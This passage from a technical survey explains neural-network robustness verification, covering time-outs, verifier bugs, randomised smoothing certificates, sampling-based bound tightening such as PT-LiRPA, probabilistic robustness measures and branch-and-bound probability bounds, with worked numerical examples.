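Certified accuracy counts undecided pairs as failures, which is safe for a lower bound. When scoring VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, the organisers instead treat an instance as robust if no tool finds a valid counterexample, even if some tools ran out of time. Troxell and colleagues point out that this relies on the tools being sound. The rule is practical for a competition, but it leaves some labels unproven.

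Leaving out the undecided pairs gives 450/800 ≈ 56%, which is correct only if the network is robust at the same share of undecided pairs as of decided ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used this rule in a study of circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. The study tested whether a circuit's output stays close to the full network's output throughout a set of perturbation balls, so "robustness" there means agreement with the full network, not with the correct label. Each query had 45 seconds for branching, and 1% timed out for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% for a traffic-sign dataset and 5% for TaxiNet, a task based on images from a taxiing aircraft.

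Hadad and colleagues left the timed-out cases out of their robustness rates. For circuits found by ordinary sampling, they report 19.2% robust on MNIST and 9.5% on TaxiNet. Each task had 100 cases, so these rates correspond to 19 of 99 decided cases and 9 of 95. Counting the time-outs as either all non-robust or all robust gives a range of 19% to 20% for MNIST and 9% to 14% for TaxiNet, where the upper figure is about half as large again as the published one. Their own method still does better, because its circuits were robust in 100% of the decided cases, but as many time-outs as on TaxiNet would leave a comparison between two methods at 9% and 12% unresolved.

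### Predicting outcomes and run times

*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) presents VeeP, a method for proving that a network's label stays the same when features such as brightness or hue change. With a single feature, the set to verify is a line of images, for example from the original to a much brighter version. VeeP verifies this line piece by piece with an existing verifier. After each piece, it uses the earlier results and run times to predict whether the verifier will succeed on a next piece of a given length, and how long that will take.

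Longer pieces cover more of the line but also take longer. For large networks or neighbourhoods, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that the run time grows roughly exponentially with the length δ, so the length proved per second is about

V(δ) = α·δ·e^(−βδ),

where α and β are constants that VeeP fits to the earlier steps (α is unrelated to the error rate of the same name). This speed is greatest at δ = 1/β. VeeP therefore chooses that length if it expects the verifier to succeed there, and otherwise the fastest length at which it does expect success. With a limit of 90 minutes, it proved at least 96% of the largest provable range on average and took 29 minutes. Branch-and-bound, which splits a piece only after failing to prove it, reached 74% in 54 minutes.

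These predictions save time, but VeeP does not turn them into probabilities of robustness. A wrong prediction is harmless because the verifier still has to prove every piece. If a proof fails, VeeP tries a shorter piece. When even the shortest permitted piece fails, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen assume the network is not robust there, which has the same effect as counting a time-out as a failure.

Troxell and colleagues chose five quantities as warning signs of a time-out, none of which depends on how a particular verifier works. They include the smallest lead among sampled points, the share of units that may switch between active and inactive, and the number of input directions to which the lead is sensitive. Another is the gap between the smallest sampled lead and a crude lower bound, relative to that lead. If the sampled lead is 0.1 and the bound is −0.3, the gap is 0.4, or four times the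 lead. In one MNIST benchmark, the last 16 problems had gaps of at least 200,000 times the sampled lead, far above the rest. Troxell and colleagues suggest that loose bounds were the main obstacle there.

A user could fit a statistical model to such quantities to estimate the probability of a certificate for each new pair. The model would need testing on networks unlike those used to build it, since Troxell and colleagues dropped many other candidate quantities for correlating only weakly with run times or time-outs. A model trained on time-outs would estimate the chance of a certificate, so estimating the chance of robustness would require examples that a complete verifier had settled.

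### Why the proved share of a ball is not a probability of robustness

If a verifier runs out of time after closing branches that cover 99.9% of a ball, it does not follow that the network is robust with probability 99.9%. A single adversarial example in the remaining 0.1% is enough to refute robustness.

Coverage alone does not determine whether a network is robust. The toy network returns the correct label A whenever |x| is below 1.5. At radius 1.501, a verifier that has proved the label correct from −1.4995 to 1.4995 has covered 99.9% of the ball, but the network is not robust, because it mislabels x = 1.501. At radius 1.4999, a verifier that has proved the label correct from −1.4985 to 1.4985 has also covered 99.9% of the ball, and the network is robust.

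If 99.9% of the ball around an input is verified, at most 0.1% of perturbations drawn uniformly from that ball can be mislabelled. This probability covers only random perturbations of that one input. An attacker may be able to search the unverified region for a mislabelled perturbation instead of drawing at random.

A low coverage figure can be just as misleading. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a verifier that has proved robustness at 99% of the intended ℓ∞ radius has covered only 0.99⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 0.04% of the ball's volume, ignoring the limits on pixel values, because almost all of that volume lies near the surface. Yet a network that is robust at 99% of the radius might well be robust at the full radius too. Converting coverage into a probability of robustness would require knowing how often complete verification succeeded for pairs with similar coverage, and that rate could differ between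 networks.

### When the verifier is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed a sound verifier, so a certified pair has probability 1 of being robust. Real tools contain mistakes, and Troxell and colleagues designed their problems to reveal them. In one design, the early layers produce exactly the same output for every point in the ball. Whatever large network comes next must then return a constant label, so its robustness follows from simple algebra. All but 22 of the 225 problems in their main test came with a mathematical reason for being robust, and those 22 relied on the numerical search described above.

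Several of the five verifiers nevertheless returned "not robust" on some of these problems. Many of the errors came from numerical tolerances, for instance when the radius was 99.9% of the largest radius at which the network was robust. In the running example, such an error would move a robust pair into the group of 350. The error is fairly easy to catch by running the network on the supposed adversarial example and checking that the example lies inside the ball.

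A false certificate is worse than a false counterexample, since it comes with no example to check. Troxell and colleagues found a bug that produced false certificates in one tool, using separate problems where the network was known not to be robust. A robustness check may have to consider several rival labels, but the tool appeared to report only the result for the last one it checked. If an allowed change to an image of a 7 could make the network label it 1 but not 9, and the tool checked 9 last, it could certify the network as robust on that image. The bug appeared only when a particular preprocessing step was switched on, and the developers have since fixed it.

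Certificates can also be wrong about the deployed network because computers round numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), a common substitute for sigmoid functions that takes less computation. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A proof about the exact function may therefore not hold for the program that runs.

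Checking the program itself is not yet reliable. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. These tools analyse C code, so the result is weak evidence about specialised network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN.

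If a verifier can issue false certificates, a certified pair is robust with probability less than 1. Suppose that half of all pairs are robust, and that the verifier certifies 90% of these and 1% of the others. A certified pair is then robust with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.005) ≈ 0.99. The 1% is hard to estimate because a bug may affect every problem of one kind and none of another. Rerunning a verifier that has a bug usually gives the same wrong answer, so a more useful check is to run a second verifier that does not share the faulty code. If the error instead comes from the verifier's own random samples, a second run may correct it.

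## Error probability of a verifier that samples

Some verifiers draw random numbers, and an unlucky draw can produce a false certificate even if the code has no bugs. The user can choose a limit on the rate of these errors in advance, unlike the rate of errors from bugs. If a run wrongly certifies a pair with probability at most 0.001, two independent runs will both do so with probability at most 0.001², or one in a million.

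### The definition of probabilistic verification

A deterministic verifier, as Li and colleagues use the term, is a sound one. They call a verifier probabilistic if, at every pair where the network is not robust,

P(the verifier answers "not certified") ≥ 1 − α,

where α is a small error rate fixed beforehand, such as 0.001. In other words, P(certified | not robust) is at most α. The definition limits only false certificates. A verifier that never certified anything would satisfy it, and Li and colleagues knew of no probabilistic verifier that was also complete.

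The guarantee α holds for each fixed network, pair and radius, with only the verifier's own draws treated as random. An attacker therefore cannot exceed α by choosing a difficult input, provided the draws are independent of the input and the attacker cannot predict them. If the verifier reuses a published random seed, its answer on each pair is fixed, and the attacker can search for a pair on which it is wrong. The guarantee also fails if someone reruns the verifier until it gives the desired answer. With a 0.1% chance of a false certificate per run, 1,000 independent runs produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

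An unfinished deterministic run has no such error rate, because the verifier does not sample and repeating the run for the same number of steps gives the same partial result. Estimating a probability for undecided pair 731 required information about similar pairs, whereas α follows from how the verifier draws its samples.

### Randomised smoothing

The probabilistic methods in the survey by Li and colleagues rely on randomised smoothing, which turns a classifier into a new one that is easier to certify. The version described here comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). They credit Lecuyer and colleagues with first proposing randomised smoothing as a provable defence. The radii in earlier proofs were smaller than necessary.

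The method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and adds Gaussian noise to the input. Each pixel receives an independent random change from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to such a noisy copy:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + noise) = c).

Suppose f gives label A to a noisy copy of x with probability p, and p is above 1/2. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then returns A at every point whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

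R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2, so with σ = 0.5 these values of p give radii of 0.5 and 1.0.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x, which moves with x. We know only that f assigns label A to a share p of the original cloud, and moving the cloud may reduce that share. The share falls fastest if the region that f labels A ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Even in this worst case, more than half of the cloud stays on A's side until its centre reaches the boundary, so g still returns A for any shift shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

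The worst case occurs, for example, when f is a linear classifier with two labels. Smoothing then leaves f unchanged, and R is exactly the distance to its boundary, so no method could guarantee a larger radius from p alone. Cohen and colleagues also give a formula that uses both p and the runner-up's probability, which can certify an input even when no label has a majority.

### The CERTIFY procedure

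For a large neural network, nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure named CERTIFY:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent label, A, as a guess for g(x).
2. Run f on n = 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many it labels A.
3. From this count, calculate a lower confidence bound on p. The method for doing so produces a bound above the true p with probability at most α.
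4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, return no answer.

Step 2 uses new copies to prevent a bias. Suppose f returns each of two labels with probability exactly 1/2. If the same copies were used to select the label and estimate its probability, a high enough count for either label would give a bound above 1/2, and the error rate would be nearly 2α. CERTIFY chooses the label before it draws the large sample, so only a high count for that label can cause an error. If step 1 selects the wrong label, CERTIFY will usually return no answer rather than a false certificate.

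Suppose f labels all 100,000 copies A, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. If the true probability were p, the chance of this would be pⁿ. The lower bound is the value at which this chance equals α:

α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

Φ⁻¹ of this bound is about 3.81, so the radius is 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.91. If f had labelled 99,000 of the copies A, the bound would be about 0.989 and the radius about 1.145, compared with 1.163 for a true p of 0.99. With 60,000 copies labelled A, the radius would be about 0.12.

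We can use CERTIFY to verify a pair (x, y) at radius ε by answering "certified" when it returns y with a radius above ε. If g is not robust at this pair and radius, we answer "certified" with probability at most α.

### What a smoothing certificate covers

The certificate applies to g, not to f, so a system has the certified protection only if it deploys g. In the example with 99,000 agreeing copies, f labeled the remaining 1,000 differently, and it may also mislabel x itself. An attacker who can query f directly may find an adversarial example well inside the certified radius.

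If the lower bound is correct, the certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, including the worst one. Nearly all the noise samples CERTIFY draws lie far outside this ball, so it is not testing random perturbations within the ball and reporting that most were harmless. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 0.5 × √784 = 14, while the radius in the example was 1.91. The theorem derives a guarantee about g near x from f's behaviour under this noise.

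Users cannot evaluate g exactly either, so deployment also requires sampling. Cohen and colleagues' PREDICT procedure runs f on noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent label if its lead is large enough, and otherwise gives no answer. The probability that it returns a label other than g's is at most α. This bound also holds at perturbed inputs, but an attacker may be able to force PREDICT to give no answer. Suppose f labels 98.9% of the noisy copies of x correctly, and the attacker moves x by 1.0. In the worst case, that share falls to about 61%. With 100 copies, a typical vote would be 61 to 39, which is too close for PREDICT to return a label at α = 0.001. With 10,000 copies, the lead would typically be large enough.

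On unperturbed photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, PREDICT gave no answer for 12% of images when it used 100 copies of each, 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

### The price of a larger radius

Cohen and colleagues smoothed a 50-layer network and ran CERTIFY on 500 ImageNet photographs, which took about 110 seconds each. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at the time. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the images correctly, and CERTIFY certified 49% at radius 0.5. The paper calls the 49% approximate certified accuracy because some of the certificates may be false.

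With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, CERTIFY cannot certify a radius above 3.81σ, even if every copy receives the same label. With σ = 0.25, this limit is about 0.95, so certifying radius 1.0 needs more noise or more samples. More noise also makes images harder to recognise. With σ = 1.00, the limit rises to 3.81, but only 44% of the images received the correct label, and CERTIFY certified 12% of all the images at radius 3.0.

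The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. With σ = 0.5 and every noisy copy assigned the same class, the radius is 1.23 for 1,000 samples, 1.60 for 10,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. Certifying a radius of 2.0 takes about 218,000 samples, and 2.5 takes about 24 million. Lowering the error rate α has much less effect on the radius. With 100,000 samples, reducing α from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet changed little when they varied α.

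A user who cares about one particular radius often needs far fewer samples. To certify radius 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the lower bound on p has to exceed 0.8413, and at α = 0.001, 40 copies that all receive the same class are enough. The user could therefore start with a small sample and continue only if the result is unclear, but every check adds another chance of a false certificate. Checking after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 copies, with α = 0.001 each time, allows a total error rate of up to 0.003. Using α/3 at each check keeps the total at or below 0.001 and only reduces the largest radius after 100,000 copies from 1.91 to 1.89. The user has to decide on the checks before looking at the counts.

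### Smoothing without random samples

The error probability is zero if the verifier evaluates the smoothed classifier exactly. Deterministic smoothing does this by replacing Gaussian noise with a small set of altered inputs and running the base classifier on all of them.

For example, suppose an attacker may change any patch of 5 by 5 pixels in an image 28 pixels wide. The base classifier labels 28 versions of the image, each showing only four neighbouring columns. The four visible columns start at a different column each time and wrap around at the edge. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes. A patch five pixels wide can affect at most eight versions. If label A wins by 24 votes to 4, an attacker who changes eight votes from A to B can reduce this only to 16 to 12. This proves that A still wins, and a second run would give the same votes.

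Such a scheme needs its own proof for each kind of perturbation, since the formula σΦ⁻¹(p) applies only to Gaussian noise. It also needs a set of versions small enough to run every one. If each of 784 pixels could independently receive one of two noise values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ versions, which is far too many.

### PT-LiRPA: sampling inside a deterministic verifier

Random samples can also help certify a network without smoothing it. Many verifiers first compute an interval for each unit, containing every value the unit's weighted sum can take in the perturbation ball. If the interval lies entirely above or below zero, the unit is always active or always inactive. If it includes zero, the verifier replaces ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. Wide intervals make these bounds loose, and the intervals tend to widen from layer to layer.

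*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) describes PT-LiRPA, a method that estimates the intervals from samples. It draws points uniformly from the ball, runs the network on each and records the lowest and highest value at every unit. It then adds a safety margin at both ends of each interval and passes the intervals to an existing verifier.

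Sampling gives tighter estimated bounds for a toy network in the paper. One unit in the second layer has a true maximum of 22. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 28, while the highest of 10,000 sampled values was 21.9. After adding margins, Marzari and colleagues obtained a lower bound of −34.9 on the network's output. The ordinary verifier gave −42, and the true minimum is −33.

Without margins, the sampled interval cannot be wider than the true one, so any error makes it too narrow, which is unsafe. For example, a unit might be inactive at every sampled point but active at an adversarial example. A verifier that treats the unit as always inactive could then issue a false certificate.

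Marzari and colleagues first bound the share of the ball that could give values lower than any sampled. If l is the lowest value in n draws, then with probability at least 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of the ball gives values no lower than l. With 4,603 draws, there is a 99% chance that at most 0.1% of the ball gives values below the lowest one sampled. That 0.1% could still contain an adversarial example, so this guarantee does not meet Li and colleagues' definition.

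The margins are meant to cover the whole ball and come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest observations. Each margin depends on the gap between the two most extreme sampled values and on the estimated shape of the distribution near its end. If each end of an interval is wrong with probability at most p, all the intervals in a network with m units are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp, so 2mp corresponds to α.

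### How reliable the PT-LiRPA guarantee is

The theory behind the margins is exact only in the limit of very many samples, and the shape of the distribution is also estimated. In the toy network, one unit computes 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ goes up to 2 and x₂ up to 3, so its maximum is 7. Marzari and colleagues report an interval for this unit that ends at 6.99, even with margins included. The final bounds on the output were still correct because the straight-line bounds were loose enough to make up for the error. A single miss doesn't refute a probabilistic guarantee, but it shows that the margins can be too small even for a linear function of two inputs.

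The number of units is a larger problem. For a network with 1,000 units, a 99% guarantee requires p = 0.01/2,000 = 0.000005. In an experiment on the size of the margins, Marzari and colleagues set p = 0.01 and describe the final results as at least 99% certain. With 1,000 units, 1 − 2mp would then be −19, so there would be no guarantee. The average margin in that experiment was about 8% to 10% of the lowest sampled value. In their formula, the margin is roughly proportional to 1/p, so p = 0.000005 would make it about 2,000 times as wide. They state that 1 − 2mp is at least 0.99 in their later comparisons, but margins that wide would probably cancel the benefit of sampling. The 99% may therefore hold only for individual bounds, not for the whole network.

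The limit of 2mp also covers only one set of intervals. When the verifier splits the problem into cases, PT-LiRPA draws new samples for each smaller region. If the ball contains an adversarial example, the intervals have to be right for every successively smaller region that contains it. With ten such regions and an error rate of 1% for each, the total error probability can be up to 10%.

Marzari and colleagues tested PT-LiRPA on problems from the 2022 and 2023 editions of VNN-COMP, by adding it to the verifier α,β-CROWN:

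| Benchmark | Problems | Undecided without sampling | Undecided with sampling | Total time without sampling | Total time with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| TLLVerifyBench (small synthetic networks) | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 s | 92 s |
| CIFAR bias field (uneven image brightness) | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

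On the first two benchmarks, both versions returned the same numbers of positive and negative verdicts. On the other two, sampling turned all eight undecided problems into positive verdicts and cut the time by about 70%. No deterministic proof confirmed these eight verdicts, so they may include errors. Marzari and colleagues describe the loss of confidence as 0.01%, but their tables list a confidence of at least 99%, which allows an error rate of up to 1%.

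The largest radius that PT-LiRPA could certify, averaged over ten images per network, was 1.6 to 3.6 times that of CROWN, an earlier deterministic verifier. It was also larger than the radius certified by randomised smoothing on six of seven networks, but this comparison is less informative because smoothing certifies a different classifier.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) introduces RF-ProVe, which uses samples to find regions of inputs with a desired output. The method generates candidate boxes with decision trees and accepts a box if all n random points inside it have the desired output. If less than 99% of a box had that output, the probability that 459 random points would all pass is below 1%. An accepted box may still contain exceptions, so acceptance does not certify robustness at every point.

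### How many certificates may be false

α limits P(certified | not robust), the probability that the verifier certifies a pair that is not robust. Someone holding a certificate wants to know P(not robust | certified), which also depends on how many pairs are robust and how many of these the verifier certifies. Setting α = 0.001 therefore does not imply that a certified pair is robust with probability 0.999.

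Suppose we run a probabilistic verifier once on each of 1,000 pairs, and it certifies half of the robust ones. If only 10 pairs are robust, we expect 5 correct certificates and up to 990 × 0.001 = 0.99 false ones. The table compares this case with a network that is robust at 600 of the pairs.

| Robust pairs | Expected correct certificates | Expected false certificates, at most | Share of certificates that may be false |
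|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 5 | 0.99 | 16.5% |
| 600 (60%) | 300 | 0.40 | 0.13% |

In general, if a share r of pairs is robust and the verifier certifies a share c of these,

P(not robust | certified) ≤ α(1 − r) / (α(1 − r) + cr).

The values of r and c are usually unknown, but the share of all pairs that receive a certificate is easy to estimate. At most a share α of all pairs receive a false certificate, so dividing α by the certified share also gives an upper limit on the share of certificates that are false. For the ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues certified on 49% of images at radius 0.5, this limit is 0.001/0.49 ≈ 0.2%. At radius 3.0, where they certified 12%, it is about 0.8%. Both certified shares are estimates from 500 images, so the true limits could be slightly higher.

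The actual share of false certificates may be much lower, because CERTIFY's error rate is rarely close to α. To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, CERTIFY needs a lower bound on p above 0.8413. Suppose g is not robust at a pair and f gives the correct label to 80% of the noisy copies. With 100,000 copies, CERTIFY would issue a false certificate only if the count of correct labels were about 35 standard deviations above its expected value, which in practice never happens. The error rate approaches α only if the true p is at or very near the threshold.

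The share of robust pairs matters most if people use a probabilistic verifier only on the hardest problems. Suppose PT-LiRPA really had an error rate of 1% and was run on problems that a deterministic verifier could not solve. If a tenth of those problems were robust and PT-LiRPA certified every robust one, up to about 8% of its certificates would be false.

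## Probability over perturbations of one input

The error rate α limits how often a sampling-based verifier can be wrong about the whole perturbation ball. Many other papers instead study the probability that a fixed network keeps its label on a fixed input when the perturbation is drawn at random. Researchers most often use "probabilistic robustness" to mean this probability.

### The failure share and the tolerance κ

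Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, defines the probabilistic robustness of a network f at an input x as

PR(x, ε) = P(f(x′) = f(x)), with x′ drawn from a stated distribution on the perturbation ball of x.

The definition includes the distribution of perturbations, which is commonly uniform or Gaussian. If PR(x, ε) = 0.999, then in the long run the network keeps its label for x on 99.9% of perturbations drawn independently from that distribution.

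Zhao compares the network's label at each x′ with its label at x, as Brau and colleagues do. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare it with the correct label y instead, so the failure share is the fraction of perturbations that the network mislabels. They credit the first formal definition to *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, by Webb and colleagues.

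A threshold turns the share back into a yes-or-no property. For a tolerance κ, the network passes at (x, y) if

P(h(x′) ≠ y) ≤ κ.

With κ = 0.01, a network that mislabels 0.3% of perturbations passes and one that mislabels 2% fails.

Robey and colleagues added such a tolerance to training in 2022. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents the approach as a balance between average and worst-case performance. The loss used in training is a number that grows as the network does worse. According to Zhao, their method uses the ρ-essential supremum, the lowest value that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of perturbations. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this value is 0 exactly when the failure share is at most ρ, so ρ has the same role as κ.

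Zhao also lists conditional value-at-risk, which averages the loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. If a failure has loss 1 and any other outcome has loss 0, then with ρ = 0.01 this measure is 0.1 for a network with a failure share of 0.001 and 0.5 for one with a failure share of 0.005, whereas the threshold does not distinguish between the two networks.

### A weaker claim, not a less certain one

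Suppose someone draws a million random perturbations of undecided pair 731, and the network labels every one correctly. If the failure share were 3 in a million, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 0.05, so the share is below 3 in a million with 95% confidence. The pair is still undecided, because an adversarial example may lie in a part of the ball that the draws missed.

A certificate with α = 0.001 is a claim that no perturbation in the ball changes the label, whereas a claim with κ = 0.001 allows one perturbation in a thousand to change it and may be provable with certainty. The toy network with lead 1.5 − |x| isn't robust at radius 1.501, but it mislabels only 0.001/1.501 ≈ 0.07% of uniform perturbations there, so it certainly passes at κ = 0.001.

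More computation can reduce α, but reducing the failure share for a given input requires a different network or milder noise. Randomised smoothing also uses noise, but Zhao classes it with the worst-case methods because it certifies the whole ball.

Setting κ = 0 nearly restores full robustness. The scores of a ReLU network are continuous, so if a rival label scores higher than the correct label at one point, it also does so in a small region around that point. Noise that can reach every part of the ball lands in that region with positive probability, but this probability can be tiny. For an image with 784 pixels, a cube with 1% of the ball's width occupies 0.01⁷⁸⁴ = 10⁻¹⁵⁶⁸ of its volume, too small a fraction for sampling to hit in practice.

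### One failure in a million

Consider a linear classifier of MNIST images with two labels and weights of equal magnitude on all 784 pixels. Each pixel may change by up to ε, and one unit is the effect of changing one pixel by ε. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction reduces the correct label's lead by 784 units. If the changes are instead independent uniform random noise, they mostly cancel out, and their total effect has a standard deviation of √(784/3) ≈ 16 units.

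If the lead at x is 77 units, or about 4.75 standard deviations, roughly one random perturbation in a million changes the label. But an attacker can change it by moving each pixel only about a tenth of the permitted distance ε (77/784 ≈ 0.1).

The difference grows with the size of the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, can have the same failure share and still have an adversarial example at 0.7% of the permitted distance.

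Trying 1,000 random perturbations of the MNIST image gives a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, and trying a million gives a 63% chance. An attacker who knows the weights can read the harmful direction from their signs and needs only one attempt. In a deep network, the harmful direction varies with the input, but attacks that follow the gradient of the lead exploit the same effect.

A failure probability of one in a million may be acceptable to a user who faces no attacker. A service that receives ten million noisy images a day, each with this failure probability, would mislabel about ten of them because of the noise.

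### Sampling rare failures

The simplest way to estimate the share of perturbations that cause a failure is to draw perturbations and count the failures. This takes many draws when failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is below one in a million takes about three million draws, even if none of them causes a failure.

Webb and colleagues used adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method draws perturbations, keeps the 10% with the smallest lead, and records the lead that separates them from the rest. It then generates new perturbations below that level by making small random moves from the ones it kept, and repeats the selection. If the recorded lead reaches zero after six rounds, the estimated share of perturbations that cause failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 10,000 perturbations per round, six rounds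 use 60,000, not counting the extra moves. At that failure rate, a plain random sample of 60,000 would have a 94% chance of containing no failures.

The method works best if the lead declines gradually towards the failures. If a small pocket of failures is surrounded by points with a large lead, the lead does not guide the survivors to it, and the estimate may be far too low. Because the estimate is statistical, it cannot prove that a network passes at κ.

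### PROVEN: linear bounds and a concentration inequality

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, calculate a guaranteed limit on the failure share without sampling. They start from an existing verifier that supplies a linear function below the lead:

lead(x′) ≥ a·x′ + d for every x′ in the ball.

Let μ = a·x + d be the value of this function at x. The function's minimum over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x is μ − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If this minimum is positive, the ordinary verifier certifies the pair.

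PROVEN replaces the minimum with a probability. If the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric and never larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(lead ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖a‖₂²)),

where ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean, and it expresses the same cancellation as in the linear classifier above.

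Suppose a has 784 coefficients of size 1. The ordinary certificate requires μ above 784ε. Certifying a failure share of at most 0.01% requires μ above 28ε × √(2 ln 10,000) ≈ 120ε. If the linear function stayed the same at every radius, PROVEN could certify a radius 6.5 times as large as the ordinary certificate could.

Weng and colleagues measured much smaller gains. Averaged over ten images per network, the certified radius at 99.99% was between 1.6% and 78.9% larger than the worst-case one. For a small MNIST network with 20 units per layer, it rose from 0.02722 to 0.04394, a gain of 61.4%. The smallest gains came from two large CIFAR-10 networks, but a better method of bounding the ReLU units raised them to between 10% and 16%.

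For the small MNIST network, lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% increases the radius only from 0.04394 to 0.04897. The gains probably fall short because the linear function has to lie below the lead throughout the ball. A larger ball makes the function looser, and beyond a certain radius it is too loose to prove anything, so a larger κ then hardly helps.

Weng and colleagues call the 99.99% a "confidence", but it is a probability over the noise rather than a statistical confidence, because PROVEN draws no samples. For the small network, at least 99.99% of perturbations drawn from a ball of radius 0.04394 keep the label ahead of a given rival, and this holds with certainty if the verifier's bounds are right. The theorem treats one rival label at a time, so with nine rivals the total failure probability could reach 0.09%.

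The guarantee is less secure for Gaussian noise, because the linear function is valid only inside the ball and Gaussian noise has no maximum size. Weng and colleagues therefore ask for noise small enough that 99.7% of it lies in the ball, and cite the rule that 99.7% of a Gaussian distribution lies within three standard deviations. But that rule applies to a single pixel. If ε is three standard deviations and 784 pixels vary independently, all of them stay within ε in only 0.9973⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 12% of noisy images.

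### Guaranteed intervals from branch-and-bound

A single linear function may be too loose to decide whether a network passes. Branch-and-bound methods divide the problem until they reach an answer, as complete verifiers do. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, split the set of inputs into boxes and run a sound verifier on each. The verifier may prove that every point in a box has the desired label, prove that no point does, or fail to prove either. The total probability of the boxes proved to have the label everywhere is a lower bound on the probability of that label. One minus the total probability of the boxes proved to have it nowhere is an upper bound.

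The toy network shows the calculation. Let x′ be uniform between −1.8 and 1.8, so that the true probability of the correct label A is 1.5/1.8 ≈ 83.3%. Both halves behave alike, so it is enough to look at positive values:

| Box | Lead of A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | at least 0.6 | always A |
| 0.9 to 1.35 | at least 0.15 | always A |
| 1.35 to 1.575 | from −0.075 to 0.15 | undecided |
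| 1.575 to 1.8 | at most −0.075 | never A |

The probability therefore lies between 1.35/1.8 = 75% and 1.575/1.8 = 87.5%. Splitting the undecided box in half raises the lower bound to 81.25%, and further splits bring the bounds as close together as the user likes. The bounds from the first table are already enough to prove that the network passes at κ = 0.3 and fails at κ = 0.1.

These bounds contain no sampling error. Boetius and colleagues can calculate exactly the probability that an input falls within a box for uniform and discrete distributions, among others, but not for Gaussian noise that is correlated between pixels. They leave rounding errors to future work. On a robustness problem for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, their method took 18 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

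Computing a probability is at least as hard as deciding whether a failure exists. Boetius and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is #P-complete for uniform inputs. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions rather than finding one. The number of boxes is also a practical obstacle, because halving the range of each of 784 pixels once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the ReLU units instead. Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the lead is a linear function of the input. The probability of a positive lead is the sum, over all these cases, of the probability that the case occurs and the lead is positive. The toy network has only two cases, x′ ≥ 0 and x′ < 0. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the probability of a positive lead is P(−1.5 < x′ < 1.5) ≈ 86.6%, and no box remains undecided.

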